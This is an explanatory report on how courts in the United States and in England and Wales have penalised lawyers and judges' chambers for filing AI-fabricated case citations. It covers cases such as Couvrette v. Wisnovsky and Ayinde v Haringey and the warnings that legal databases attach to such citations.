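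The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify his order, which named people and groups who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate replaced the order and at first attributed the problems to clerical errors.

Both judges gave fuller explanations in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, released in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each judge said the draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual review and that he had since tightened his procedures.

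Lawyers often give similar explanations, but the consequences differed because Rule 11 does not cover a judge's own ruling. A party harmed by such a ruling can appeal or ask the judge to correct it, and anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge.

Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings within weeks, while Scott's order stood for almost eight months. The most likely reason is that the losing lawyers in New Jersey and Mississippi checked the rulings closely and complained at once. Fleischman appealed Scott's order without noticing that some of its cases were fake.

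### Fabricated cases in legal databases

Even a judge who exposes a fabricated case usually has to name it. In *Payne*, the court gave a full citation for *Bryant v. State* when it noted that the case appears not to exist. Westlaw and Lexis then add the ruling to their databases, where lawyers search for authorities by name and subject.

The databases had no method for handling false citations in rulings in 2023, when they briefly published the fake *Varghese* opinion as searchable text. According to UNC Law Library, they now leave the false citation in the ruling because it is part of the official record, but they put a warning at the top and try not to link the citation to anything. Both databases have sometimes linked a fake case to the real decision at the same volume and page, which is dangerous because a working link suggests that the case is genuine. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing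 a new system to prevent such links, along with a pink triangle containing a red exclamation mark to warn readers.

Westlaw usually adds its warning within a day or two of publishing a ruling. By June 5, 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, so at least one of them lacks some of the rulings or has not labelled them. Westlaw has also added an entry for lawyers' use of AI to its subject index, which it has maintained for more than a century.

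The Westlaw warning says that a party or lawyer probably used AI to generate the citations, and that they "are not attributable to the Court". This is accurate for a ruling like *Mata* or *Payne*, where the court quotes false citations to condemn them. It would be wrong for Neals's opinion, whose errors came from his own chambers, and misleading for Scott's order, which relied on the prosecutor's cases as law. The newer Lexis warning avoids this problem by saying only that a decision refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

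About three-quarters of the decisions with a Lexis warning come from federal courts, but the big databases carry far fewer rulings from state trial courts, where proposed orders are common, so most of the problem may not be in federal courts. A false citation in an unpublished state order is unlikely to mislead lawyers in other cases. But the order still decides its own case, and it may never get a warning label unless someone appeals and a higher court checks the citation.

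## How US courts set the penalty

Federal judges have no standard scale of penalties for false citations. Rule 11 requires only that a sanction be no harsher than deterrence requires. To decide how harsh that is, judges usually consider the number of false citations, any earlier warnings, the lawyer's candour once questioned, each lawyer's part in the filing, and the cost to the other side. An appeals court will overturn the decision only if the judge abused their discretion, so judges have plenty of room to differ.

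### A price for each false citation

The Oregon Court of Appeals has tried to make the calculation predictable. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, decided in December 2025, it set a fine of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. Three months later, in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, it applied the formula to a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, which came to $16,500. The court capped the fine at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and introduced new office procedures, according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, a guide from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

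One justification for charging twice as much for an invented quotation as for an invented case is that invented quotations are harder to catch. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit similarly worried that real cases cited for things they do not say "may prove more dangerous to our profession in the long run" than invented ones, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice the error.

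The total also depends on what the judge counts. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements in the briefs before the Sixth Circuit, but left out typing errors and anything arguable. He wrote that including them would have raised the number considerably.

### *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*

In October 2026, the largest American penalty in Charlotin's database was still one from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers for $12 million, claiming that they had conned their mother into giving up the business. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, practised in California and appeared pro hac vice, which lets a lawyer from elsewhere take part in a single case, usually alongside a local lawyer. The local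 lawyer was Tim Murphy of Portland.

In January 2025, Brigandi filed a motion for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, that cited two nonexistent cases. His next brief, in April, cited seven more. On the same day, the brothers' lawyers identified the first two and suggested that AI had hallucinated them. Brigandi filed a notice of corrections that did not fix the passages relying on these cases, and then a third brief that cited another six. Together, the three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed eight fabricated quotations to real sources.

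On May 7 the brothers' lawyers sent Brigandi a draft Rule 11 motion. He refused to accept sanctions, but on May 26 he filed amended briefs. They omitted the nonexistent cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, now with no authority. In one place he kept an invented passage and removed only its quotation marks. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke wrote that Brigandi had "attempted a coverup". An honest correction on May 26 would still have come within Rule 11's 21-day safe harbour.

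Clarke used the Oregon formula for the fine and then added the brothers' legal fees and costs:

| Part of the total | Calculation | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for nonexistent cases | 15 × $500 | Brigandi | $7,500.00 |
| Fine for fabricated quotations | 8 × $1,000 | Brigandi | $8,000.00 |
| Fees and costs | 85% of $94,704.38 | Brigandi | $80,498.72 |
| Fees and costs | 15% of $94,704.38 | Murphy | $14,205.66 |
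| **Total** | | | **$110,204.38** |

Brigandi's own share is $95,998.72. (NPR's April figure of $109,700 for one Oregon lawyer is close to the total for both lawyers.) Fees and costs make up 86% of the total. Clarke reasoned that the fine was not enough by itself because "[a]ttorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," and one who knew the price of each fake might decide that it was worth paying. The other side's fees and costs are harder for a lawyer to predict than the fine.

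Murphy signed none of the briefs and told reporters that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" them. But a local court rule required him to participate meaningfully in the case, and he had emailed that Brigandi would handle the whole motion. Clarke had warned the lawyers a month earlier about breaking local rules. Murphy's failure to take part allowed the false citations through, according to *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026). Clarke added that local counsel does not ordinarily have to verify the lead lawyer's citations, so Murphy was penalized for exercising no oversight at all. The Delaware judge who fined two lawyers in November did not penalize their local counsel.

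Clarke also struck out the briefs and dismissed Couvrette's claims with prejudice, so she cannot bring them again. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), from the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar, links the dismissal to evidence that she had taken part in the misconduct. The brothers described her as a serial litigant who had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Neither she nor Brigandi offered evidence to the contrary, and Clarke wrote that their silence "speaks volumes". He also cited the number of false citations and the lack of candour or apology, and concluded that if any AI case deserved dismissal, this one did.

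The evidence against Couvrette is not strong, since it is mainly her opponents' allegation and her failure to answer it. However, she had several chances to explain who wrote the briefs, and the arrangement with her lawyer was unusual because he worked for free and his son was dating her daughter. In July 2026 Brigandi told the court that he had never used AI. That could be true if his client wrote the briefs, but it would not excuse him for filing them. By June he had not paid the $15,500, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. Couvrette's side has appealed later rulings in the case to the Ninth Circuit.

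### Candour and earlier warnings

Between February and June 2026, three federal appeals courts imposed sanctions for false citations. All three treated the lawyers' behaviour after the court questioned them as a reason for a heavier penalty.

Heather Hersh's $2,500 fine in *Fletcher v. Experian*, for 21 errors and evasive answers, was the lightest of these penalties. In June 2025, a Texas magistrate judge had found that she "acted recklessly" in another case. He ordered no payment but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to one. Hersh then swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. Elrod noted that an admonition can be enough when the misconduct was unintentional and a first offence, and the lawyer has already apologised. Hersh was far from meeting that test, so the Fifth Circuit's fine looks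 lenient.

In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit imposed the same fine on each of two lawyers but also suspended them. Mike Sethi signed the briefs for a family seeking asylum, and his colleague William Rounds argued the appeal. The opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, *Eduardo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder*. The government's lawyers did not point them out, but Rounds found them while preparing for the hearing. Sethi asked the court to replace them with the real cases *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, calling the originals "typographical errors".

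The judges did not believe him. A typing error might change one digit, but both citations had the wrong volume and page numbers, and one also had the wrong year. Neither replacement supported the point it was cited for, and Sethi had to reword his argument to make *Lai* seem relevant. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that it was "possible". An unlicensed employee had written the briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

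The court then found five more citations to nonexistent cases, including *Eduardo* again, in briefs that Sethi had filed for other clients. In one of those appeals, Sethi later filed a correction that called the fake cases "errors" without disclosing that they did not exist. The Ninth Circuit found this inadequate, because a lawyer who only replaces a fake case with a real one does not correct the earlier claim that the fake case was real.

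Sethi and Rounds said they had not suspected AI because their firm banned it. This is possible, but it does not explain why Rounds told the judges flatly that nobody had used it. The court held that candour includes admitting uncertainty. It fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It also ordered them to send the ruling to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm, including those not involved in the case, must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether they used AI. The court wrote that an honest account in the first correction might have led to a lighter penalty.

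The Sixth Circuit's penalty in *Whiting* was the most expensive of the three. Van Irion and Russ Egli had brought three appeals over disputes that began at a city fireworks show. They refused to answer the court's questions about their citations and accused it of harassment. Bush ordered them to pay $15,000 each, plus all of the other side's legal fees on appeal and double its costs. Courts often award only the fees that the misconduct caused, but he found the briefs so unreliable that he treated the appeals as frivolous in their entirety.

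He chose $15,000 because the misconduct affected three appeals and because smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate". The lawyers' disciplinary records also counted against them. Tennessee's highest court had publicly censured Egli in 2017 for lack of candour. A federal trial court had suspended Irion for five years in August 2025, while the appeals were under way, for lying to it. Some of the appeals challenged earlier sanctions, so the two lawyers had committed further misconduct while disputing those penalties.

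The number of errors explains little of the difference between these penalties. *Fletcher* had 21 errors and *Whiting* had somewhat more, yet each lawyer in *Whiting* paid six times as much, not counting fees. The *LNU* opening brief had only two nonexistent cases and two misattributed quotations, but the court suspended the superiors of the lawyers who wrote it from practicing there for six months. Defiance, dishonesty and repetition explain the penalties better, but not fully, because Hersh was also evasive and had been sanctioned before.

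Lawyers who see the same warning repeatedly have the weakest excuse. According to the order in *OShea v Novak* (2025), a federal judge in Florida dismissed four cases in July 2025 after one lawyer put AI-generated authorities into filings in eight related cases. The lawyer also had to pay more than $85,000 in fees.

### Each lawyer's part in the filing

When several lawyers are involved, judges have to decide how to divide the penalty. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. A Wyoming federal judge fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and two lawyers who signed it $1,000 each. The judge also revoked the drafter's permission to appear in the case, although the drafter had been honest, had withdrawn the motion promptly and had paid the other side's fees.

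A court can penalize a supervisor who neither wrote the filing nor added anything to it. In April 2026 a California magistrate judge fined Lenden Webb, a lawyer in Fresno, mainly because he had failed to oversee a colleague who filed fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes this kind of sanction as rare. In *LNU*, by contrast, Rounds did not sign the briefs but received the same penalty as Sethi because he had misled the judges himself.

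In the most disputed of these decisions, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the court gave the same penalty to three lawyers with very different roles. They worked for a large firm defending the State of Alabama in a prison lawsuit. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) describes how five fabricated citations got into two routine motions seeking evidence. One lawyer drafted the motions. A partner revised them and added the citations from ChatGPT, against the firm's policy. The drafter checked the partner's changes for style and factual accuracy, but not the citations, and filed the motions. The head of the practice group skimmed one of them.

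Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give her ruling to every client, colleague, opposing lawyer and judge in their current cases. She did not sanction two lawyers whose names appeared on the motions but who had not worked on them. Nor did she sanction the firm, because it had sensible AI policies and responded thoroughly, reviewing 2,400 citations in 330 filings and finding no other fabricated ones.

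### Removal from a case and suspension

A lawyer removed from a case loses fees and reputation, and the court no longer has to check that lawyer's filings. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, removed every lawyer in the case, which concerned legal fees that a Louisiana lawyer said the city owed him. In November 2025, Aycock could not find several authorities cited in the briefs, and the problem turned out to affect both sides.

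Judge Aycock removed four lawyers from a case over AI errors, one local and one from out of state on each side, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* reports that Rob Freund, a lawyer who follows such cases, suggested the clients had effectively paid for a chatbot "to argue against itself". Aycock criticised the lawyers' "practice of blindly relying on technology", as quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. She barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her court's district for two years. The fines for all four totalled $8,000, according to *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (Mealey's, 2026).

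A lawyer banned from one court can still work elsewhere, and only the authorities that license lawyers can stop them from practising throughout a state. In an early example, Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill in November 2023 for a year and a day. He had to serve only 90 days of this if he completed two years of probation. Crabill had blamed a legal intern for fake cases, then admitted six days later that he had used ChatGPT.

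California's State Bar followed in 2026, suspending Sepideh Ardestani for a year but putting the suspension on hold after 30 days. She denied that AI had caused her citation errors, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026) reports that the bar also charged two other lawyers. Ardestani's 30 days are fewer than Crabill's 90, so licence suspensions have not clearly become harsher as court penalties have. Two suspensions are too few to establish a trend, and disciplinary cases often take years.

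### Whether harsh penalties outrun the harm

Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, argue that *Johnson v. Dunn* went too far. The motions stated the law correctly, the other side lost little beyond the time needed to find the errors, and the lawyers admitted their mistake and apologised. Artigliere and Hamilton therefore think Manasco could have ordered payment of the extra costs. They also object that she found all three lawyers reckless to a degree "tantamount to bad faith", although two of them did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

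Manasco relied on the court's inherent power because neither Rule 11 nor Alabama's duty of candour covered careless requests for evidence. She could use that power to sanction any of the three only if she found bad faith or something equivalent.

Artigliere and Hamilton propose that judges rate each case as high, medium or low on four factors: the harm done, each lawyer's culpability, the response after the error was discovered, and the need for deterrence. Mostly low ratings would lead to fees, training or a written admonition. High ratings would justify removal, suspension from the court or referral to the bar. They also want opposing lawyers to raise isolated errors by phone or email before going to the judge.

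This would make judges explain their reasoning and would probably have produced different penalties for the three Alabama lawyers. Penalties could still vary, because two judges could rate the same conduct differently. A private warning between lawyers also works only if the recipient responds honestly. In *Couvrette*, the brothers' lawyers pointed out fake cases in April, but Brigandi's next brief contained six more.

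Courts justify these penalties mainly as deterrence. In *Johnson*, Manasco acknowledged that her penalties exceeded those in earlier AI cases, but wrote that "no lesser sanction" would deter others, correct the misconduct or protect the court's authority. Bush later listed *Johnson* among the decisions that showed the Sixth Circuit could have "gone much further". An Arizona magistrate judge followed *Johnson* within weeks, removing a lawyer from a benefits case and making her write to the three judges to whom she had attributed fictitious decisions.

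The Ninth Circuit also rejected the common defence that a fake citation is harmless if the legal point it supports is correct. It likewise rejected the defence that the fake citations concerned minor points, because unnecessary material wastes the court's time and may increase the client's bill.

Artigliere and Hamilton's objection is strongest for the two lawyers who relied on a trusted partner. A lawyer who signs a motion should check its citations, but failing to do so once is different from the practice at Sethi's firm, where lawyers did not normally check citations. The objection is weaker for the partner who ignored a ban on using ChatGPT in this way. Artigliere and Hamilton also accepted in 2025 that courts should act sternly if hallucinations became an "avalanche", but argued that the reported cases were still few compared with the millions of filings each year. By February 2026,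 Elrod was describing the problem as "getting worse—not better".

### Whether similar conduct draws similar penalties

Judges agree more on which factors matter than on what penalty to impose. Five days before *Johnson*, an Illinois bankruptcy judge imposed a $5,500 fine over a brief with fabricated quotations and nonexistent authorities, and ordered the lawyer who filed it and a senior partner to take a training course. The lawyer had accepted responsibility and withdrawn the brief.

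*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) is an even closer comparison, because several experienced lawyers there also failed to check one another's work. This was the case in which Ellis George shared an AI-generated outline with K&L Gates. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed to oversee part of the case, questioned two citations in the brief. The lawyers removed those two and resubmitted the brief with the other errors still in it. Wilner ordered the firms to pay $31,100 but did not sanction or name the individual lawyers, whose apologies he found sincere. The Alabama lawyers also apologised and, unlike the lawyers in *Lacey*, had not sent a judge a second faulty version of the same brief.

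Some differences in penalties have good explanations. The lawyer in *Doiban* cited about as many fakes as Brigandi but paid $10,000 rather than almost $96,000. The *Doiban* lawyer had cooperated, while Brigandi had tried to hide the problem and also had to pay his opponents' fees. Other differences look more like luck. *AI sanction cases archive* (2025), a blog that collects American decisions, describes a Georgia case in which the court awarded $10,000 in fees for nonexistent cases, and *Cruz v. United States*, in which a California federal judge ordered a lawyer to explain one nonexistent case. The judge in *Cruz* then ruled for the lawyer's client and closed the case without mentioning the order again.

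Judges can reasonably treat one fabricated citation more leniently than several, but penalties are still hard to predict from these rulings. The financial penalty is easier to estimate than the risk of removal or a widely circulated reprimand, which may do more damage to a career. A Texas federal judge told MIT Technology Review that many of his colleagues had overreacted, since "lawyers have been hallucinating well before AI".

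### Whether clients should suffer

Rule 11 bars courts from fining represented clients for bad legal arguments, but those clients can still lose their cases. Clarke could not fine Couvrette for such arguments, but he could end her $12 million claim.

American courts generally hold clients responsible for what their lawyers do. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit after a lawyer missed a conference, reasoning that the client had chosen the lawyer. A client who loses this way can sue the lawyer for negligence, but usually has to prove that the original case would have succeeded.

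In *Lacey*, Wilner denied the client's request for evidence even though he acknowledged that she was "clearly not at fault". His stated reason was that lawyers would stop citing fake law if it made their clients lose. She lost only that request. The judge in the New York case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026) went much further and entered judgment against a client because of its lawyer's false citations. The case also led to the $39,000 fee award against the lawyer in October.

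Other courts have treated clients separately from their lawyers. The Sixth Circuit did not sanction Whiting himself because it had no evidence that he had taken part in his lawyers' misconduct. The Ninth Circuit ruled in favour of the asylum seekers in *LNU* seven months before it suspended their lawyers. The Florida judge who dismissed four cases did so without prejudice, so the clients could file again.

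The client's involvement is a sensible test for whether to dismiss a case. Dismissal punishes someone responsible if the client helped produce the false citations. It is hard to justify against an innocent client while the judge can still refuse to consider an argument with no real authority behind it, make the lawyer pay for the other side's work and remove the lawyer from the case.

Removing lawyers from a case also hurts their clients. Aycock accused neither client in *Withers* of wrongdoing, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026), but both lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers.

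## The powers of courts in England and Wales and the Ayinde judgment

American judges usually set the penalty for a false citation themselves. In England and Wales, judges can criticise a lawyer by name and make the lawyer pay for wasted work, but they leave most of the punishment to the professional regulators.

### Solicitors, barristers and their regulators

England and Wales has two main kinds of lawyer. Solicitors advise clients and run their cases. Barristers, also called counsel, specialise in arguing in court and drafting legal arguments, and a solicitor usually hires one for a particular case. Most barristers are self-employed and share premises and staff in groups called chambers. A new barrister first trains there as a pupil, supervised by more experienced members.

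The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers. Either can bring a serious case before a disciplinary tribunal, which can end the lawyer's career. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal has struck off a foreign lawyer who used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations to defend himself before it, according to *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026).

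Solicitors and barristers owe duties to the court that override their duties to clients, so a client's instructions never justify misleading a judge. Barristers must not mislead a court knowingly or recklessly, a wider prohibition than the American duty of candour, which forbids only knowing falsehoods. Solicitors must not mislead a court even by omission, must not waste its time, and remain accountable for work that others do for them. False citations may also breach the SRA's broader principles. One set of allegations before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) lists them as breaches of the duties to uphold the proper administration of justice, maintain public trust and act with integrity.

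### The Hamid jurisdiction

The High Court has an inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties lawyers owe it. Judges call the use of this power to hold lawyers to account the Hamid jurisdiction, after a 2012 immigration case. The solicitor in that case had waited until the last minute to ask for an urgent order stopping his client's removal from the country, and had not told the court all the facts.

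*The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) sets out the procedure. A judge who suspects an abuse refers the matter to a designated colleague, the Hamid judge, who may write to the lawyer asking why the court should not refer them to their regulator. The lawyer normally answers in a witness statement, according to Crimeline's *Referrals for improper applications a warning shot from the High Court*. If the court wants to hear more, it can summon the lawyer to a public hearing. It can then refer the lawyer to the regulator, consider a wasted costs order, or do both. It may also publish its order with the lawyer's explanation. Crimeline describes the hearing as "a very public flogging", even for lawyers the court does not refer.

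The letter resembles an American order to show cause, except that it warns of a referral and not of a fine.

Before chatbots, judges used this procedure mainly against lawyers who abused the system for urgent applications. One solicitor demanded urgent relief from a three-year-old decision. Another practitioner argued that a client was suicidal and psychotic, but knew or should have known that this was false or inconsistent with the client's own medical evidence. The power extends beyond immigration cases and claims against public bodies, so the courts needed no new rule to deal with AI. The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber also claims the power, as Goldsmith Chambers (2021) noted in a presentation for practitioners.

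### What the court can do

In *Ayinde v Haringey; Al-Haroun v Qatar* (2025), decided on 6 June, Dame Victoria Sharp, then president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, and Mr Justice Johnson set out the responses available to courts. The mildest is a public admonition. The lawyers before them had argued that public criticism was already a heavy punishment and reduced the need for anything more. Sharp accepted that public criticism hurts, but wrote that admonition alone is unlikely to be enough "save in exceptional circumstances", because fake material poses such a risk to the administration of justice.

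Sharp considered referral to the regulator likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court, whether or not AI produced them.

A wasted costs order makes a lawyer personally pay costs caused by their conduct. The court must find that the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this caused a party unnecessary expense, and that an order is just in all the circumstances. Before making the order, the court must give the lawyer a chance to make written submissions or attend a hearing. A judge can start the process without an application from the other side.

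The court can also strike out a case or part of one. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), a former solicitor appealing against his removal from the profession cited 25 cases that did not exist. The SRA pointed them out well before the hearing, but he never withdrew them. He said his grounds of appeal should stand because the arguments were sound even if the cases were not real, but Mr Justice Fordham struck out the grounds.

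Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison. In the worst cases, the court can refer a lawyer to the police for perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The offence requires deliberately placing false material before the court to interfere with justice. Sharp expected such referrals to be extremely rare. She knew of one barrister who had gone to prison over a fake authority, in a case that did not involve a chatbot. He received a 12-month sentence for deliberately causing another person to put the authority before a court, and was later disbarred, in 2008.

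When choosing among these responses, judges consider how the false material reached the court, whether the lawyer gave an immediate and truthful explanation, and what the lawyer did to limit the damage. They also weigh the time and money others lost, the effect on the case, proportionality, and the need to enforce proper standards. American judges would recognize most of these factors.

### Five fake cases and "cosmetic errors"

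Frederick Ayinde was homeless and had serious kidney disease. Haringey council in north London decided he was not a priority for housing. In July 2024 he had a heart attack, and in August a county court judge quashed the council's decision. Ayinde asked the council again for housing while it reconsidered. When the council did not respond, Haringey Law Centre, a charity, helped him apply for judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully.

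Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister, drafted the grounds for the claim. Besides *El Gendi*, she cited *Ibrahim v Waltham Forest*, *H v Ealing*, *KN v Barnet* and *Balogun v Lambeth*. None of the five cases exists, and each came with an invented ruling that supported Ayinde's argument. In *Ibrahim*, for instance, the High Court had supposedly quashed a council's decision for failing to consider the applicant's medical needs. Mr Justice Ritchie, who heard the first dispute over the citations, asked "Why put a fake case in?" because he thought this part of Ayinde's argument was good and the medical evidence strong.

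The council's solicitor wrote to the law centre on 4 February 2025, saying that he could not find the five cases. Two weeks later he wrote again, saying that they did not exist and that the council would seek wasted costs. A paralegal at the law centre repeatedly asked Forey for copies. Forey instead drafted a reply to the council. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who runs the centre, changed "me" and "I" to "we" and approved it. In the email, sent on 5 March, the law centre offered "deepest apologies" but refused to explain the citations. It called them "cosmetic errors" and suggested that the council itself look for authorities supporting Ayinde's points.

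By the time of the hearing on 3 April, the council had housed Ayinde and the two sides had settled everything except costs. Forey told Ritchie that she kept copies of cases in a box, and a list of what each had decided, and that she had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from the list. He did not believe her, because she could not have had a copy of a case that does not exist. He could not determine whether she had used AI, because she had not given sworn evidence, but he found that she had included the cases without caring whether they were real. He was sure that the conduct of both Forey and the law centre was improper and unreasonable. He was less sure that Forey had been negligent, because he thought that depended on whether she had used AI without checking the result.

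Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He also reduced the costs that the council owed Ayinde's side from £13,500 to £6,500, taking £2,000 from Forey's fees and £5,000 from the law centre's. Losing parties in England usually pay much of the winner's costs, so a judge can penalise the winner's lawyers by cutting what they recover. Here the £7,000 cut was larger than the £4,000 wasted costs order. The council was also at fault, having ignored so many court orders that Ritchie barred it from defending the claim.

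He told the council to send his rulings to both regulators, and on 9 May he referred the case to the Hamid judge.

### Whether Forey was in contempt

The hearing before Sharp and Johnson on 23 May focused on whether to begin contempt proceedings, according to *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) by Kingsley Napley, which represented the law centre without charge.

Putting false material before a court is contempt if the person intends the court to treat it as genuine and either knows that it is false or does not honestly believe that it is true. Negligence is not enough. The court first asks whether a contempt may have been committed, and then whether to start proceedings, in which the contempt must be proved to the criminal standard. In the earlier case of *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), two self-represented litigants had relied on a summary of a nonexistent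 case. Mr Justice Kerr "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" decided against proceedings because he doubted that any judge could be sure, as the criminal standard requires, that they had known it was fake.

Forey now said that she had never kept cases in a box and did not think she had told Ritchie that she had. She said her list came from websites and denied using AI for legal research. The evening before the hearing, she filed a second statement saying that she might have searched Google and relied on AI-generated summaries without realising what they were. Nobody could check the list, because she had deleted it in April on the advice of a senior member of her chambers. Her solicitors searched the internet for the five cases and found them only in Ritchie's judgment and reports about it.

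The judges also noticed that the passage on *El Gendi* used the American spelling "emphasized", although Forey used the English spelling in her letters. On 10 April, a week after Ritchie's hearing, a barrister standing in for Forey in another Haringey Law Centre case told the county court judge that Forey's written arguments also cited several nonexistent cases.

Sharp saw two possible explanations. Either Forey had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used AI and her denial in a signed witness statement was untrue. Both would be contempt, so the case passed the first stage.

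Under the second explanation, the contempt lies in the false denial, not the citations, so a barrister who carelessly filed citations invented by a chatbot and admitted it at once would not be in contempt. Forey's second statement hinted at a third explanation, that she might have copied an AI summary from a search page without recognising it, in which case her denial would have been wrong but honest. The judges gave this little weight because she offered no evidence for it and her own counsel did not directly argue it. That was reasonable at the first stage, where the court decides only whether there may have been a contempt, but the point would have been harder to dismiss at a trial.

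The judges nevertheless decided not to start proceedings, for five reasons. Summary proceedings were a poor way to settle the disputed facts. Nor could the judges use them to examine the people who had trained and supervised Forey or given her the work. A judge had already criticised Forey publicly, and her regulator would investigate. Forey was extremely junior, apparently working beyond her competence, and in difficult circumstances at home and at work. Finally, the judges' main concern was that lawyers should understand the consequences of using AI without checking it. Sharp added that the decision was "not a precedent", so a more experienced barrister could not expect the same treatment.

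The court referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board, although Ritchie had already referred her and she had reported herself. It wanted the regulator to examine whether her accounts were truthful, how the list came to be deleted, and whether her chambers had supervised her properly. Forey said nobody had checked her written work. Her chambers disputed that it had supervised her inadequately.

Amadigwe did not know that the cases were fake, so the question of contempt did not arise, but the judges referred him to the SRA over his response to the council's letters and his choice of such an inexperienced barrister. They cleared the paralegal completely. Her name was on the "cosmetic errors" email, so Ritchie had reasonably assumed that she wrote it. But internal messages, which Ayinde later allowed the court to see, showed that she had passed every question to Forey or Amadigwe and followed their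 instructions.

### The solicitor who relied on his client's research

Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and QNB Capital over an alleged breach of a financing agreement. In spring 2025 he asked Mrs Justice Dias to cancel an extension of time she had given the defendants. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, each filed a witness statement in support. Eighteen of the 45 citations in these statements and the two men's letters to the court were to nonexistent cases, including one attributed to Dias herself. She rejected the request and referred the matter to the Hamid judge.

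Al-Haroun accepted responsibility, saying he had found the citations with public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had trusted them completely. Hussain admitted using his client's research without checking it. Hussain's counsel told the court that this "could not be worse". Sharp found it extraordinary that the lawyer had relied on the client for legal research "rather than the other way around".

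Hussain had put far more fake cases before a court than Forey, but he came less close to contempt proceedings. The judges were satisfied that he had not known the cases were fake. Sharp observed that an attempt to deceive Dias with a decision she had never made "was always going to fail". Hussain had also admitted the error, apologised, stopped handling litigation and reported himself to the SRA, but the court still referred him and his firm to the regulator.

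The court took no action against Al-Haroun because it was concerned with the lawyers' conduct. It also did not refer a barrister who had seen the documents and advised against making the request, but had not warned that the citations were fake. He had not put them before the court, and the parties disagreed about exactly what he had advised.

### What the judges asked of the profession

Lawyers had received several warnings by 2025. The Bar Standards Board wrote about *Mata v. Avianca* in October 2023, the SRA warned about hallucinations that November, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, issued guidance in January 2024. Sharp concluded that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient".

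She therefore said that heads of chambers, managing partners of law firms, and regulators must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands their duties when using AI. Lawyers called to future Hamid hearings can expect the court to ask whether their leaders have done this. The judges also sent the judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society (which represents solicitors), and the council of the Inns of Court (the barristers' professional associations). They asked all three to consider urgently what more to do.

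Sharp did not specify any measures, so a head of chambers could not tell from the judgment whether a training session would be enough or whether someone should check every pupil's citations. Her warning still puts pressure on organisations, which a penalty for one lawyer might not do. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Alabama prison case, the law firm was not sanctioned, partly because it had sensible AI policies. Given Sharp's view of unenforced guidance, an English court might also ask whether anyone followed those policies.

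### How this differs from Rule 11

Unlike a Rule 11 fine, a wasted costs order compensates the other side, even when the judge raises the matter. Judges can also make the order for negligence, so English courts can avoid the American dispute over whether a judge must find bad faith. Lawyers have no 21-day safe harbour in which to withdraw a fake case and escape the order, although prompt correction counts in their favour.

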